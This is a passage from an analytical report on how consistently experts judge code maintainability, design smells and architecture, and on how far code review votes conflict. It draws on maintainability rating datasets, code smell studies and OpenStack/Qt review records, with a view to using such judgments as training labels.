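The raters discussed so far mostly judged short snippets or student assignments, and many were students themselves. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner had 70 professionals judge production code. The participants were quality analysts, software engineers and researchers from 17 companies and universities, including BMW, Facebook and Oracle. They submitted 1,976 ratings, and 519 Java classes from five open-source projects and four commercial systems received at least three valid ones. A class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it, and in Java it normally has its own file.

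Participants read one class at a time and responded to five statements: the code is easy to read, its meaning is clear, it is complex, it should be split into smaller pieces, and overall it is maintainable. The four answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. Like Buse and Weimer, Schnappinger and colleagues let raters interpret the words in the statements intuitively. They also showed raters no code measurements, so that nobody would judge a class by its line count without reading it.

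### Choosing classes and checking ratings

The nine projects contain 15,714 files, far more than volunteers could rate. A random sample would have included few of the unusual classes that interest quality analysts, so the researchers measured properties such as size and nesting, used a clustering algorithm to group similar classes, and put the classes in a queue. The queue began with one class from each group, ordered from the smallest group to the largest. Each later round added about 3% of each group, with a minimum of one class per group.

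In Art of Illusion, a 3D modeling program with 470 files, the smallest group had ten files. A random sample of 47 files would have had a 65.5% chance of including at least one of them, while the queue guaranteed four. Unusual classes therefore make up a larger share of the dataset than of the projects, which probably makes agreement easier, since extreme classes are easier to tell apart than average ones.

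Anyone could register on the rating website, so the researchers checked for careless answers in two ways. They gave a starting weight of zero to contradictory ratings, such as those that marked a class as maintainable but also unreadable, unclear and highly complex. They also measured each person's speed in characters per second. They discarded ratings more than two standard deviations faster than average, reduced the starting weight of those that were only somewhat fast, and did not penalize slow ones.

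The website's game-like scoring system showed participants how often they seemed to be wrong. Anyone who saw this figure before they had finished rating had a reason to rate more like the majority, which may have made the judgments less independent.

### How often the experts disagreed

The ratings contain 2,872 pairs in which two people judged the same class. To measure disagreement, Schnappinger and colleagues numbered the answers from 1 to 4 and added up the differences over the five questions, so a pair could differ by at most 15 points. The two people differed on at least one question in 73.4% of the pairs. The researchers call a total difference of more than five points significant dissent, and they found it in 17.2% of the pairs. The difference was more than ten points in 1.2% of the pairs.

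The study gives no chance baseline for these figures, but one is easy to calculate. Two people who pick among four answers uniformly at random differ by 1.25 points per question on average, or 6.25 points in total. If their five answers are independent of each other, the comparison looks like this:

| Total difference | Experts | Random answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 0.1% |
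| More than 5 points | 17.2% | 62.5% |
| More than 10 points | 1.2% | 2.7% |

The five-point threshold is lenient, because even random answers stay within it more than a third of the time. The experts do far better than random in the first two rows, but less so in the third. An expert's five answers tend to be high or low together, so two experts who disagree about a class often disagree on all five.

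Uniform guessing is also too weak a baseline. In the final labels, 78% of the classes are maintainable, and two people who answered "maintainable" at random 78% of the time would agree on 66% of the classes. On the four-point scale, two people who drew answers at random from the distribution of the final labels would differ by about 0.98 points on the overall question. If the other questions were about as lopsided, the total difference would be about 4.9 points. So two people who knew only that most of this code is fine would, on average, not count as seriously disagreeing.

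The 17.2% is a share of pairs, although *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) restates it as a share of files. Every class has at least three pairs of raters, so the share of classes with at least one serious disagreement is probably higher.

In one case, two experts gave nearly opposite ratings, 13 points apart. One considered the class readable, clear, simple enough and maintainable, while the other rejected all four judgments. According to Schnappinger and colleagues, the class mixes simple methods with complex ones, and its variable names explain little but its documentation is good. A reader who relies on the comments and pictures a typical change to a simple method can reasonably call it maintainable. It is also reasonable to call it hard to maintain if you expect the complex methods to cause most of the work and don't trust comments to stay accurate. Both experts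 read the code correctly but weighed its features differently, and perhaps imagined different future changes.

Experts sometimes agreed on the details but reached different verdicts. In 24 cases, two people gave the same answers to the first four questions but different answers to the last.

### Agreement within one company

Serious disagreement was less common among colleagues, occurring in 9.9% of the pairs within one company compared with 17.2% overall. This fits the strong agreement among the ten JetBrains developers. Schnappinger et al. consider two explanations. Much of the disagreement may come from personal preferences, which colleagues could share because they follow the same norms. Or it may come from differences in domain experience. For example, an engineer who works on car software may find insurance code harder to follow than someone who knows the insurance business.

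If colleagues agree more because they share norms, they should agree more than strangers on any code, including open-source programs that none of them has worked on. A training team that raised agreement by choosing colleagues as raters would then be choosing one company's taste. If colleagues agree more because they know the same domain, the advantage should shrink or vanish outside it, and a training team could raise agreement by choosing raters who know the subject. The researchers say they would need more ratings per class to separate the two explanations.

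The comparison is also weak because colleagues may have rated a different mix of classes from everybody else, including some they already knew. Only authorized people could see the commercial code, mainly employees of the company that owned it. The study also doesn't report how many pairs the 9.9% is based on. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 17%. And the researchers looked at several groups of users, of which only this one stood out. Looking at several groups makes it more likely that one will differ by chance.

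### Computing a consensus

The researchers needed one label per class to use as a training target. They could not gather the participants for a discussion, so they adapted a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining the diagnoses of several doctors. It estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability at the same time, although neither is known at the start.

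Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 20 classes as easy or hard to maintain. All three agree on ten. Ana disagrees with both of the others on two classes, Ben does on four, and Carla does on four.

The calculation can start with the majority label of each class as a first guess at the true label. Compared with these labels, Ana is wrong on 2 of the 20 classes (10%), and Ben and Carla are each wrong on 4 (20%).

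Next, these error rates become weights. If the two labels are equally common, a rating from someone who is right 90% of the time supports a label at odds of 9 to 1, and a rating from someone who is right 80% of the time supports it at 4 to 1. On the two classes where Ben and Carla outvote Ana, their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, against Ana's 9 to 1. The probability that their label is correct is now 16/25, or 64%, whereas the first guess treated it as certain.

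The error rates then need updating, because there is a 36% chance that Ben and Carla were both wrong on those two classes. The new error rates give new probabilities, and the calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing. The error rates settle at about 5% for Ana and 28% for Ben and Carla. On each disputed class, Ana's label now has a 72% probability of being correct, although Ben and Carla outvoted her.

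This is because Ben and Carla disagree with each other on eight classes, while Ana disagrees with each of them on only six. If each class has one correct rating and people err independently, the person who disagrees least with the others is probably the most accurate.

This example gives each rater a single error rate. The full method can estimate how often each rater gives each wrong answer for each correct one, so it can adjust for someone who is always one point too harsh. That takes a lot of data, because a four-point scale requires 12 estimates per rater. The 70 participants submitted an average of 28 ratings each.

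A bigger difficulty is the assumption that every class has one true label. This makes sense in medical diagnosis, where a patient either has a disease or doesn't. But for the class that received opposite ratings from two experts, it means at least one of them was wrong, even though both had good reasons.

The assumption makes the labels more consistent, but it does so by underrepresenting a minority with a consistent taste. Suppose 30% of raters hold a different standard, which changes their verdict on one class in five. With three randomly chosen raters per class and majority voting, the minority would decide about 22% of these disputed classes, the ones where it has at least two of the three votes. But the method may learn that minority raters are "wrong" 20% of the time and the others only 2%. One majority rater's verdict then has odds of 49 to 1, against a combined 16 to 1 for two minority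 raters, so the method favors the majority's standard with a probability of about 75% even where it is outvoted two to one.

Schnappinger's dissertation, *On Machine Learning Assisted Software Maintainability Assessments* (2023), reports that the most probable label for a class's overall maintainability had an average probability of 89%. This probability was at least 70% for 87% of the classes, and the lowest was 44%. These figures hold only if the method's assumptions do, and Schnappinger warns that different participants would have produced different values.

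The probabilities also do not show how the experts' votes were split. Bertrand, Ciappelloni and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and Extension of Schnappinger's Study on Human-level Ordinal Maintainability Prediction*, describe them as the share of experts who chose each answer. But the sample printed in *Evaluation of large language models for assessing code maintainability* (Dillmann, Siebert and Trendowicz, 2024) includes a readability label with a probability of 0.95, and three or four votes cannot produce that share. Anyone who reads a high probability as near-unanimity will overestimate how far the experts agreed.

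### How close one expert comes to the consensus

An individual expert's overall rating matched the consensus label 70% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53. Many of the disagreements were small. Schnappinger reports an average squared gap of 0.414 between an expert's rating and the consensus, compared with 1.775 for guesses drawn from the distribution of labels. This implies a quadratically weighted kappa of roughly 1 − 0.414/1.775, or 0.77.

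Each expert's rating correlates with the consensus partly because it is one of the three or four ratings used to compute it. If the consensus were a plain average of four ratings, a correlation of 0.77 with it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.46 between two experts. This rough estimate is higher than the 0.26 to 0.37 between two raters in the studies of snippet readability.

The professionals' expertise and the wide range of class sizes may each explain part of the difference. The open-source classes range from 4 to 1,627 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, and almost anyone can see that the longest will be harder to maintain than the shortest.

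### Counting lines works as well as an expert

Schnappinger and his coauthors trained classifiers to predict the consensus labels from 132 measurements of each class. For their main results, they tested each classifier on a project it had not seen in training. The best one chose the correct label out of four 72.9% of the time, slightly more often than the average expert. A classifier that always answered "strongly agree" that the class is maintainable would have been right 54% of the time. The best classifier's Cohen's kappa was 0.51, slightly lower than the average expert's.

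Four of the five most informative measurements were of size: the length of the longest method, the length of the class, the amount of code in its methods and the average method length. The fifth was cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow.

Bertrand and colleagues then tested how well size alone predicts the maintainability labels. They used the 304 open-source classes, the only ones that Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner could release in *A Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020). One task was to separate maintainable from unmaintainable classes. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random maintainable class above a random unmaintainable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other task was to predict each class's label on the four-point scale. They scored it by the average squared difference between the predicted and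 actual labels, where lower is better.

| Method | Two groups (AUC) | Four labels (squared gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Fixed rules based on line count | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Models trained on size alone | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Models trained on all 33 measurements | 0.97 | 0.27 |

For the two groups, the fixed rule classifies a class as maintainable if it has fewer than 275 lines. The expert figures come from the full set of 519 classes, so the comparison is approximate. The models in the table were trained on classes from the same projects as the test classes. On unseen projects, the best AUC fell to 0.90.

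Borg and colleagues repeated the comparison with commercial tools and likewise found an AUC of 0.95 for line count and 0.83 for the average expert. The gap overstates the advantage of counting lines, because a line count can rank all the classes from shortest to longest, while an expert's yes-or-no verdict sorts them into only two groups. Using a cutoff of 275 lines to sort the classes into two groups lowers the AUC for line count to 0.84, practically the same as the average expert's.

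Still, such a crude rule matches the consensus as well as a professional who has read the code does. The consensus partly removes individual experts' quirks, and much of what remains seems to be a shared dislike of long files. The questionnaire may have encouraged this dislike, because participants had to consider whether the class should be split just before they gave their overall verdict.

The experts' shared judgments reflect more than size, however. Adding other measurements barely improves the separation into two groups, but it reduces the squared gap on the four-point scale from 0.35 to 0.27, so these measurements help distinguish a good class from a fairly good one.

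Borg and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.95 for Code Health, a score that combines 25 code smells (patterns, such as an oversized class, that are thought to signal a design problem). Two of the three researchers work for CodeScene, which sells Code Health, and the third had been an intern there. To their credit, they still report how well plain line counting did. The maintainability rating of SonarQube, a widely used code checker, had an AUC of only 0.60. SonarQube divides the estimated time to fix rule violations by the estimated time to write the file, so a few trivial violations can give a tiny file a bad rating. One five-line class got a D, the second-worst grade, although the experts considered it maintainable.

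Adding a measure from early language models to line count did not noticeably improve predictions of the experts' ratings. Dillmann and colleagues measured how poorly ten models predicted the code in each class. The largest was a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. They expected bad code to be harder to predict for a model trained on a lot of code. Before they accounted for length, less predictable classes got higher ratings, because long classes were more predictable and experts rated them lower. Among classes of similar length, less predictable code did get lower ratings. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, and the researchers did not ask them to judge the code.

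### What a rating of one class leaves out

Participants saw a single class and its place in the project's folders, but none of the code around it. They therefore could not judge coupling, which is how much classes depend on each other, or notice that another file contained a copy of the same code. Schnappinger and colleagues acknowledge that coupling and duplication are major aspects of quality, but left them out because studying the code around every class would have taken the volunteers too long.

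This limits what a model can learn from the labels. Suppose an AI system splits a 600-line class into four 150-line classes that constantly call each other and have to change together. Each new class would probably be rated better than the original and would pass the 275-line rule. But a developer who wants to change one behavior may now have to read four files. A reward based on these labels would favor the split whether or not it helped. To judge the split properly, a rater would have to look at the design across classes.

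Adding an automatic measure of coupling would not easily fill the gap. In *Revisiting Inter-Class Maintainability Indicators* (2023), Gregor, Schnappinger and Pretschner compared 12 measures of coupling, inheritance and copied code with the number of lines developers revised while maintaining three large open-source projects. Every measure was associated with more work in some periods and less in others. Revised lines are an imperfect measure of effort, since one difficult line can take a day, but the results don't support a fixed formula that would work across projects.

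## Design flaws and architecture: do experts see the same problems?

Schnappinger's raters saw one class at a time, so they could not judge how the parts of a program fit together, which matters a great deal to developers. Börstler, Bennin and colleagues (2023), in *Developers talking about code quality*, interviewed 34 professionals, teachers and students, 22 of whom had worked as developers. In their written definitions of code quality, 82% mentioned readability and 65% mentioned structure. No other property was mentioned by more than 38%.

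### What "structure" covers

Most of the interviewees also brought code, 130 examples in all, and explained what they liked and disliked about it. The researchers broke these explanations into 721 cause-and-effect statements, such as that an overly large function is harder to understand. Structure was the most common cause, appearing in 212 statements.

But "structure" covers many qualities, and they can conflict. Börstler and colleagues included modularity, low coupling, lack of duplication, encapsulation (hiding a part's inner workings from the rest of the program), elegance and "doing one thing". Suppose the billing and shipping parts of a program contain the same ten lines for checking an address. Moving those lines into a shared function removes the duplication, but both parts then depend on that function, and a change made for shipping can break billing. One developer may prefer the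 shared function and another the two copies, though both would say they care about structure.

Several of the researchers independently categorized 86 statements by developers. They mostly agreed on which benefit a developer was describing (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85), but often disagreed on which property of the code the developer credited for it (alpha of 0.43).

The interviewees also disagreed about remedies. One said writing comments improves the code itself, while another found that comments interrupt the reader's train of thought. A third would rather split a long function into smaller ones whose names explain what they do. Experienced developers also drew on a wider range of reasons. Structure, documentation and readability made up 82% of the causes named by people with no professional experience, but only 58% of those named by the most experienced group. Experience may bring developers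 closer on some points while giving them more considerations to weigh differently.

### Three code smells

Code smells are an attempt to make such judgments more specific. In a well-known catalog from 1999, Martin Fowler and Kent Beck described 22 of them as signs that code may need refactoring, which means improving its structure without changing what it does. Three of the most studied are:

- **Long method:** a method that is too long to understand easily, often because it does several jobs. An example is a 150-line method that checks an order, calculates the tax, charges the customer and sends a receipt.
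- **God class, or blob:** an oversized class that does too much of the program's work. An example is a `Shop` class that tracks stock, sets prices, sends emails and plans deliveries.
- **Feature envy:** a method that mostly uses another class's data, which suggests that it belongs in that other class.

This method has feature envy:

```python
class Invoice:
    def address_label(self, customer):
        return f"{customer.name}, {customer.street}, {customer.city}"
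```

It belongs to `Invoice` but uses nothing from it. Moving it to `Customer` would put it next to the data it needs.

None of these definitions includes a cutoff. Hozano, Antunes and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms on Detecting Code Smells*, note that one developer may consider any method of more than 100 lines too long while others disagree. Souza (2017), in *Histrategy*, raises other questions, such as whether blank lines and comments count, and whether a method is still a problem if the technology in use forces it to be long. Feature envy also has recognized exceptions. Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*, note that some standard designs break the rule on purpose. One is Strategy, in which several interchangeable classes each contain one way of doing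 a task.

### Students agree on what they can count

Fowler and Beck left out exact criteria because they believed "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition". Mäntylä tested how widely people share that intuition in *Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability* (2005). In the first experiment, 46 software engineering students rated ten Java methods from 1 to 7 for the smells long method, feature envy and long parameter list (too many inputs). They also answered on a five-point scale whether they would refactor each method. In the second experiment, 36 other students answered only the refactoring question and gave their reasons.

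Mäntylä measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the methods in the same order and close to 0 when many raters' rankings are unrelated. For m raters, the average rank correlation across all pairs of raters is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so the results can be compared with those for readability. For scale, Mäntylä also calculated W for the five judges at a ski-jumping competition.

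| What the raters judged | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two raters (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Ski jumps | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Long parameter list | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Long method | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Whether to refactor, second experiment | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Whether to refactor, first experiment | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Feature envy | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The students agreed about length and parameters almost as well as ski-jumping judges agree with each other. Their agreement about feature envy was lower than that among the students and online volunteers who rated the readability of snippets.

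The high figures come from things a program can count. The number of lines correlated at 0.82 with the ratings for long method, although the students' handout also described long methods as doing several tasks and being hard to reuse. The number of parameters correlated at 0.86 with the ratings for long parameter list. The ten methods also made counting easy, since they ranged from 9 to 84 lines and from zero to six parameters. For feature envy, six code measurements together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings. Judging feature envy requires knowing about the other classes, but the students had only a printout of each method, a diagram of the program and five minutes per method. Some of their disagreement may therefore reflect missing information.

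The students saw different problems in the code, and their agreement on whether to refactor was low. Each student mostly acted on the problems they saw. Their own smell ratings explained 62% of the variation in their decisions, twice as much as the code measurements did.

One method in the second experiment checks whether a person matches a set of search criteria. Mäntylä thinks it is in the wrong class because it belongs with the data about the person. Only 2 of the 36 students mentioned this in their written reasons, while 17 complained about a very long statement and 7 said the method was fine. The other 34 may have disagreed with Mäntylä, missed the problem or thought it too minor to mention. A model trained on the students' comments would learn much more about long statements than about where a method belongs.

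### Where developers draw the line

Developers who agree on which method is longer can still disagree on which methods are too long. Souza had 75 developers from universities and companies judge 15 code smells. For each smell, 12 developers judged whether it was present in the same 15 pieces of code, answering yes or no. The methods they judged for length ranged from 42 to 192 lines.

All 12 developers said that two of these methods had the smell. On three other methods, one developer disagreed with the other 11, and on the remaining ten, at least two differed from the rest. No two developers gave the same answers for all 15 methods.

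These counts limit how high agreement could have been. Twelve developers form 66 pairs. With one dissenter, 55 of the pairs agree, and with two dissenters, 46 do. Averaged across the 15 methods, at most 76.5% of pairs therefore gave the same answer. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is at least 50% when calculated from everyone's pooled answers, so Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was at most (0.765 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.53.

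This ceiling applies to a smell that Mäntylä's students ranked very consistently. Part of the reason is that Souza chose suspicious code, with no nine-line methods that everybody would consider acceptable. Differing cutoffs also matter. Two developers may agree that a 150-line method is worse than an 80-line one but disagree on whether the 80-line method is too long, because one draws the line at 60 lines and the other at 100. Preference pairs avoid this problem because they don't need a cutoff, unlike a rubric for judging whether a method is too long.

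Specialists did not agree well either. Alkharabsheh and colleagues asked 92 people, including some who had published research on design smells, whether five classes from the search library Apache Lucene were god classes or had feature envy. Across their experiments with people and detection tools, they report that there was generally no agreement, and that where there was some, it was mostly poor or fair. The result for people is imprecise, however, because it depends heavily on which five classes the researchers picked, and adding raters doesn't change that.

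Detection tools can't resolve these disagreements, because their results differ too. Alkharabsheh and colleagues ran five tools on 12,587 classes from 24 projects. All five flagged 24 classes as god classes, while 1,418 classes were flagged by just one tool. Each tool's makers chose their own cutoffs.

### Professional ratings of severity

The largest of these collections, *MLCQ* (Lewowski and Madeyski, 2020), contains 14,739 reviews of 4,770 pieces of Java code by 26 working developers. Each review rates one of four smells as absent, minor, major or critical. The smells are blob, long method, feature envy and data class, which is a class that holds data but does little with it. *Detecting code smells using industry-relevant data* (Madeyski and Lewowski, 2023) reports that the reviewers received no guidelines for choosing a severity. If the first reviewer reported a smell, a second checked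 the same code, and a third reviewed it if those two disagreed.

Feature envy again seems to have caused the most disagreement. Reviewers rated it major or critical in 166 reviews. But when Madeyski and Lewowski used each method's median rating as its consensus label, only 20 methods were labeled major or critical. If no method had more than three reviews, those 20 account for at most 60 of the severe ratings, and the other 106 or more went to methods with milder consensus labels.

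The dataset is less informative about problems that reviewers missed. Code that the first reviewer considered clean did not normally get a second review, so a flaw the first reviewer missed usually went unrecorded, even if another developer would have caught it. The ratings also come from a narrow group, since eight developers at one company wrote about 55% of the reviews.

Madeyski and Lewowski then trained classifiers to predict the consensus labels from measurements of the code. They scored the predictions with a correlation on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best classifiers reached 0.81 for long method, 0.57 for data class, 0.51 for blob and 0.31 for feature envy. The classifiers used older statistical methods, not language models, so the scores don't show what current AI can do. The scores do fit the pattern in Mäntylä's data, where long method was easy to measure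 and feature envy was not. Feature envy was also the rarest of the four smells, so the classifiers had fewer examples of it to learn from.

*Developers' perception matters*, a study of 63 developers and ten code smells, found that the accuracy of all seven machine-learning methods it tested depended on how much the developers agreed. Lewowski and Madeyski (2022), in *How far are we from reproducible research on code smell detection?*, find it counterintuitive that several publications report high accuracy for smell detectors when developers agree so little. One possible explanation is that researchers often test detectors against consensus labels, which leave out dissenting opinions.

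### Dissent about a password

Raters can disagree even about smells that sound like plain facts, such as a password written directly into the code. In *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?*, Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues (2025) studied labels for nine security smells in infrastructure code, the scripts that set up servers. Seven graduate students with some background in infrastructure code or security had labeled the scripts, with three students rating each one. A smell went into the dataset if at least two of its three raters agreed on it, and for 46.3% of those smells the third rater disagreed. No single rater or type of smell accounted for most of the disagreement.

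Dissent among the raters affected how a detection tool scored against these labels. The tool raised many warnings that counted as false alarms because they did not match the majority's label. In 46.4% of them, at least one rater had also reported a problem on that line, though not always the same one. Under majority labeling, such a warning counts as just as wrong as one about code that all three raters considered clean.

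Masoumzadeh and colleagues contrast their 46.3% with 1.6% for ordinary source code. Souza's results suggest that 1.6% is unusually low. Three raters drawn at random from Souza's 12 would split on at least 35% of the methods they judged for length.

### From classes to architecture

A program's architecture is how it is divided into modules, which modules may depend on which others, and where abstractions allow one part to be swapped for another. Many programs have layers, such as one for the screens users see, one for business rules and one for storing data, and each layer uses only the one below it. Good code inside the modules doesn't guarantee a good architecture. One interviewee in a study by Börstler and colleagues looked at some code more closely and noticed that it had no real layer for the application's own logic.

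None of these smell studies had several architects judge the same whole system, so they don't show how much experts agree on where to put a module boundary, whether a program needs another layer, or when to add an abstraction. Feature envy is the smell closest to these questions, because it concerns which class should be responsible for a task, and it produced the lowest agreement in Mäntylä's experiments. But architects who know a system well might agree better than students who had five minutes to judge a printout. The ten colleagues at JetBrains, who shared a codebase, may have agreed unusually well about readability for a similar reason.

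Some evidence suggests that experts differ on general principles. Börstler and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Correia and others interviewed 22 engineers, quality consultants and researchers to link nine properties of a system, such as its size and the complexity of its parts, to the components of maintainability in an international standard. The experts reached no consensus on the links. They might still have agreed about a particular system, since people can support the same design for different reasons.

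Automatic measurements can't readily replace the experts. Another study cited by Börstler and colleagues examined code changes that developers had described as intended to improve coupling, complexity or a similar quality. Most of the measurements tested did not reflect the improvement the developers believed they had made. Either the measurements missed a real improvement or the developers were wrong about their own changes, and the comparison alone can't show which.

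### One payment feature, two designs

Suppose an online shop accepts cards and bank transfers. A developer could write the payment feature as one plain function:

```python
def pay(order, method):
    if method == "card":
        return card_service.charge(order.card, order.total)
    if method == "transfer":
        return bank_service.request(order.account, order.total)
```

Another developer could define an interface, which states what every payment method must be able to do, and write two implementations of it:

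```python
class PaymentMethod:
    def pay(self, order):
        raise NotImplementedError

class Card(PaymentMethod):
    def pay(self, order):
        return card_service.charge(order.card, order.total)

class Transfer(PaymentMethod):
    def pay(self, order):
        return bank_service.request(order.account, order.total)

METHODS = {"card": Card(), "transfer": Transfer()}

def pay(order, method):
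    return METHODS[method].pay(order)
```

Both versions handle cards and transfers in the same way. As with the two email functions, the first is shorter and the second keeps each case separate. Which design is better depends on facts that are not in the code:

| Fact | Favors the function | Favors the interface |
|---|---|---|
| New payment methods | None planned | Several planned |
| New operations, such as refunds | Several planned | Few planned |
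| Who will add payment methods | The team that owns this code | Separate teams or outside partners |
| Other code that depends on the payment method | Almost none | Checks in many places |
| What the team is used to | Plain functions | Interfaces |

The first two rows conflict. With the interface, you can add a payment method by writing one new class, but adding refunds means editing every class. With plain functions, you can add refunds by writing one function that covers both payment methods, but adding a new payment method means editing every function.

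Two experts can agree on all of this and still choose differently because they expect different numbers of new payment methods. Suppose both estimate that the interface takes three extra hours to build now and will save one hour on each new method. An expert who expects five new methods would choose the interface, for a net saving of two hours, while an expert who expects only one would choose the function, because the interface would take two more hours than it saved.

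A third expert might prefer to wait. Building the interface now takes three hours. Converting the function later would take, say, four hours, but would be necessary only if the new methods arrive. Waiting therefore takes less time on average if the chance of their arriving is below 75%. This expert could choose the function even if they think the shop will probably need the interface one day.

Code smells don't resolve the disagreement. If the shop never adds another payment method, a reviewer could criticize the interface for speculative generality, a smell in Fowler and Beck's catalog that means building for needs that may never arise. If the shop adds ten, the plain function could grow into a long method, which is also a smell. `Card.pay` fits the literal definition of feature envy too, since it uses the order's data and none of its own, but the design follows the Strategy pattern, a recognized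 exception to that smell.

Experts comparing these two versions could give contradictory preference labels even if they would agree once they knew the shop's plans. Majority voting would then favor the version that suits the future most raters imagined, which may not be the one this shop faces.

An experiment could measure how much of the disagreement comes from such assumptions. Researchers would show both versions to two groups of architects and tell only one group that two other teams will add four payment methods next year. They would also ask everyone how many new methods they expect and how long each change would take. If the informed group agreed much more, then much of the disagreement came from missing facts. To check that the architects were not just following a strong hint, the researchers could tell a third group that no new methods are planned and see whether it settles on the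 plain function. Any disagreement remaining within the informed groups would come from different estimates of the work involved, or from taste.

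## Reviewers' votes and merge decisions on real code changes

Developers who review changes to their own project have much of the context that raters in experiments lack. They know the surrounding code and often the plans for it, and they may have to maintain what they accept. Open-source projects publish their reviews, so model developers can collect many of these judgments. Much of the discussion in reviews is about code quality. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which reviewers raised about three maintainability problems for every functional defect.

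### How reviewers vote

Hirao and colleagues studied the open-source communities OpenStack, which makes software for running cloud services, and Qt, which makes a toolkit for building applications. Both use Gerrit, a review tool where people score patches and comment on them.

When an author uploads a patch, automated checks first look for obvious faults. Reviewers then read the patch and can give it one of these scores:

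| Score | Meaning | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Approve for merging | Core reviewers |
| +1 | Agree, without approving | Anyone |
| 0 | No position | Anyone |
| −1 | Disagree, without blocking | Anyone |
| −2 | Block | Core reviewers |

Core reviewers are the project's maintainers, and under OpenStack's review guide only they can give +2 or −2 scores. An OpenStack patch normally needs two +2 scores, while a Qt patch needs one. An approved patch then goes through stricter automated tests before it becomes part of the project.

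A −1 is rarely a final verdict, because reviewers expect the author to upload an improved version, which they then score.

### How often votes conflict

Hirao and colleagues examined the two most active projects in each community, using records up to January 2018. They focused on the 49,694 patches that had more than one reviewer. On 15% to 37% of these, depending on the project, at least one person voted for and at least one voted against the same version of the patch. As a share of all patches, the figures are lower, especially in Qt, where most patches had only one reviewer:

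| Project | Patches with several reviewers | Of these, with opposing votes | Share of all patches (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova (OpenStack) | 21,224 | 32% | 26% |
| Neutron (OpenStack) | 9,936 | 37% | 30% |
| QtBase (Qt) | 12,459 | 19% | 6% |
| Qt Creator (Qt) | 6,075 | 15% | 2% |

These percentages are not agreement coefficients, and they don't show that Qt's reviewers agree more than OpenStack's, because more votes create more chances for a conflict. If every reviewer voted in favor at random 80% of the time, two reviewers would conflict on 32% of patches, three on 48% and four on 59%. Patches without opposing votes averaged about four reviewers in the OpenStack projects and just over two in the Qt projects, which could explain much of the difference.

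Patches with equally strong opposing votes (+2 and −2, or +1 and −1) were still merged 71% of the time on average. Three quarters of the conflicts had appeared by the third version of the patch in Qt and the fourth in OpenStack, and patch authors often went on to fix what the critics had objected to. The negative vote and the decision to merge may therefore both be right, because they apply to different versions of the code. A dataset built from these records has to match each vote to the version the reviewer saw.

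The order of the votes also made a difference. This table gives the share of patches that the projects merged, as a range across the four projects:

| Opposing votes | Positive vote first | Negative vote first |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 43–58% | 75–94% |
| +2 and −1 | 81–88% | 90–96% |
| +1 and −2 | 19–59% | 33–56% |
| +1 and −1 | 69–81% | 65–90% |

The largest difference is in the top row. A core reviewer who approves a patch after a colleague has blocked it has usually had a chance to read the objection and decide that it is wrong or no longer matters, so the late approval may be a sign that the dispute is nearly over rather than the reason the patch is merged. The evidence is also limited, because only 91 patches across the four projects had a −2 followed by a +2, and only four of those were in Qt Creator.

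### Disputes over quality, scope and timing

To find out what the conflicts were about, Hirao and colleagues read the discussions of all 305 patches in Nova and QtBase that had both a +2 and a −2. They also read a random sample of 630 patches with only a +1 and a −1.

The researchers found no real disagreement in 407 of the 630 weaker conflicts (65%). Typically, the reviewer who voted −1 had noticed a problem that the reviewers who voted +1 had missed. These conflicts came from differences in how thoroughly reviewers read the patch rather than in taste. Averaging the votes in these cases would be a mistake because it would give a middling score to a patch with a known fault.

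Nearly all the conflicts between a +2 and a −2 were real, but many had little to do with the code. Release planning came up in 107 of Nova's 244 such conflicts. In one, a reviewer approved a patch, but another blocked it because it was too late in the release schedule, then withdrew the block after the release. Senior OpenStack reviewers use a "procedural −2" for this purpose. Release planning came up in only 2 of QtBase's 61 conflicts, so the meaning of a −2 depends partly on how a project organizes its releases.

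Hirao and colleagues also looked at why authors abandoned patches. After a conflict between +2 and −2 votes, the reason was unrelated to the patch's content in 54% of cases in Nova and 61% in QtBase, often because another patch had already fixed the problem. But after a real conflict between +1 and −1 votes, the reason was in the patch itself in 68% of cases in Nova and 73% in QtBase, and usually concerned its design.

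Disputes over scope are harder to classify. One core reviewer in QtBase approved a patch, but another blocked it, wanting it to cover more. The two reviewers argued for five days without agreeing. The author abandoned the patch a month later and never submitted another to QtBase. The reviewers disagreed about what the patch should do, and the code may have been good for the purpose its author chose.

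A model trained only on merge decisions would treat all these cases as judgments of code. Suppose a project merges a patch in March and blocks an equally good one in April because a release is due. Training on that pair would teach the model a difference in quality that doesn't exist. Dataset builders can remove such pairs when the review discussion gives the reason, but some discussion happens elsewhere. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2022) notes that developers and reviewers at some companies also talk face to face. The 22 developers interviewed for the paper considered conflict in reviews common and normal.

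### Why live votes are not independent

In live review, people can see earlier votes before they cast their own, and even a moderate amount of copying would make agreement look much better than it is. The two hypothetical reviewers described earlier agreed on 70 of 100 snippets, for a kappa of 0.20. If the second reviewer copied the first one's label half the time and judged independently the other half, their raw agreement would rise to 85% while chance agreement stayed at 62.5%. Kappa would triple to 0.60, even though their independent judgments would agree no more often than before.

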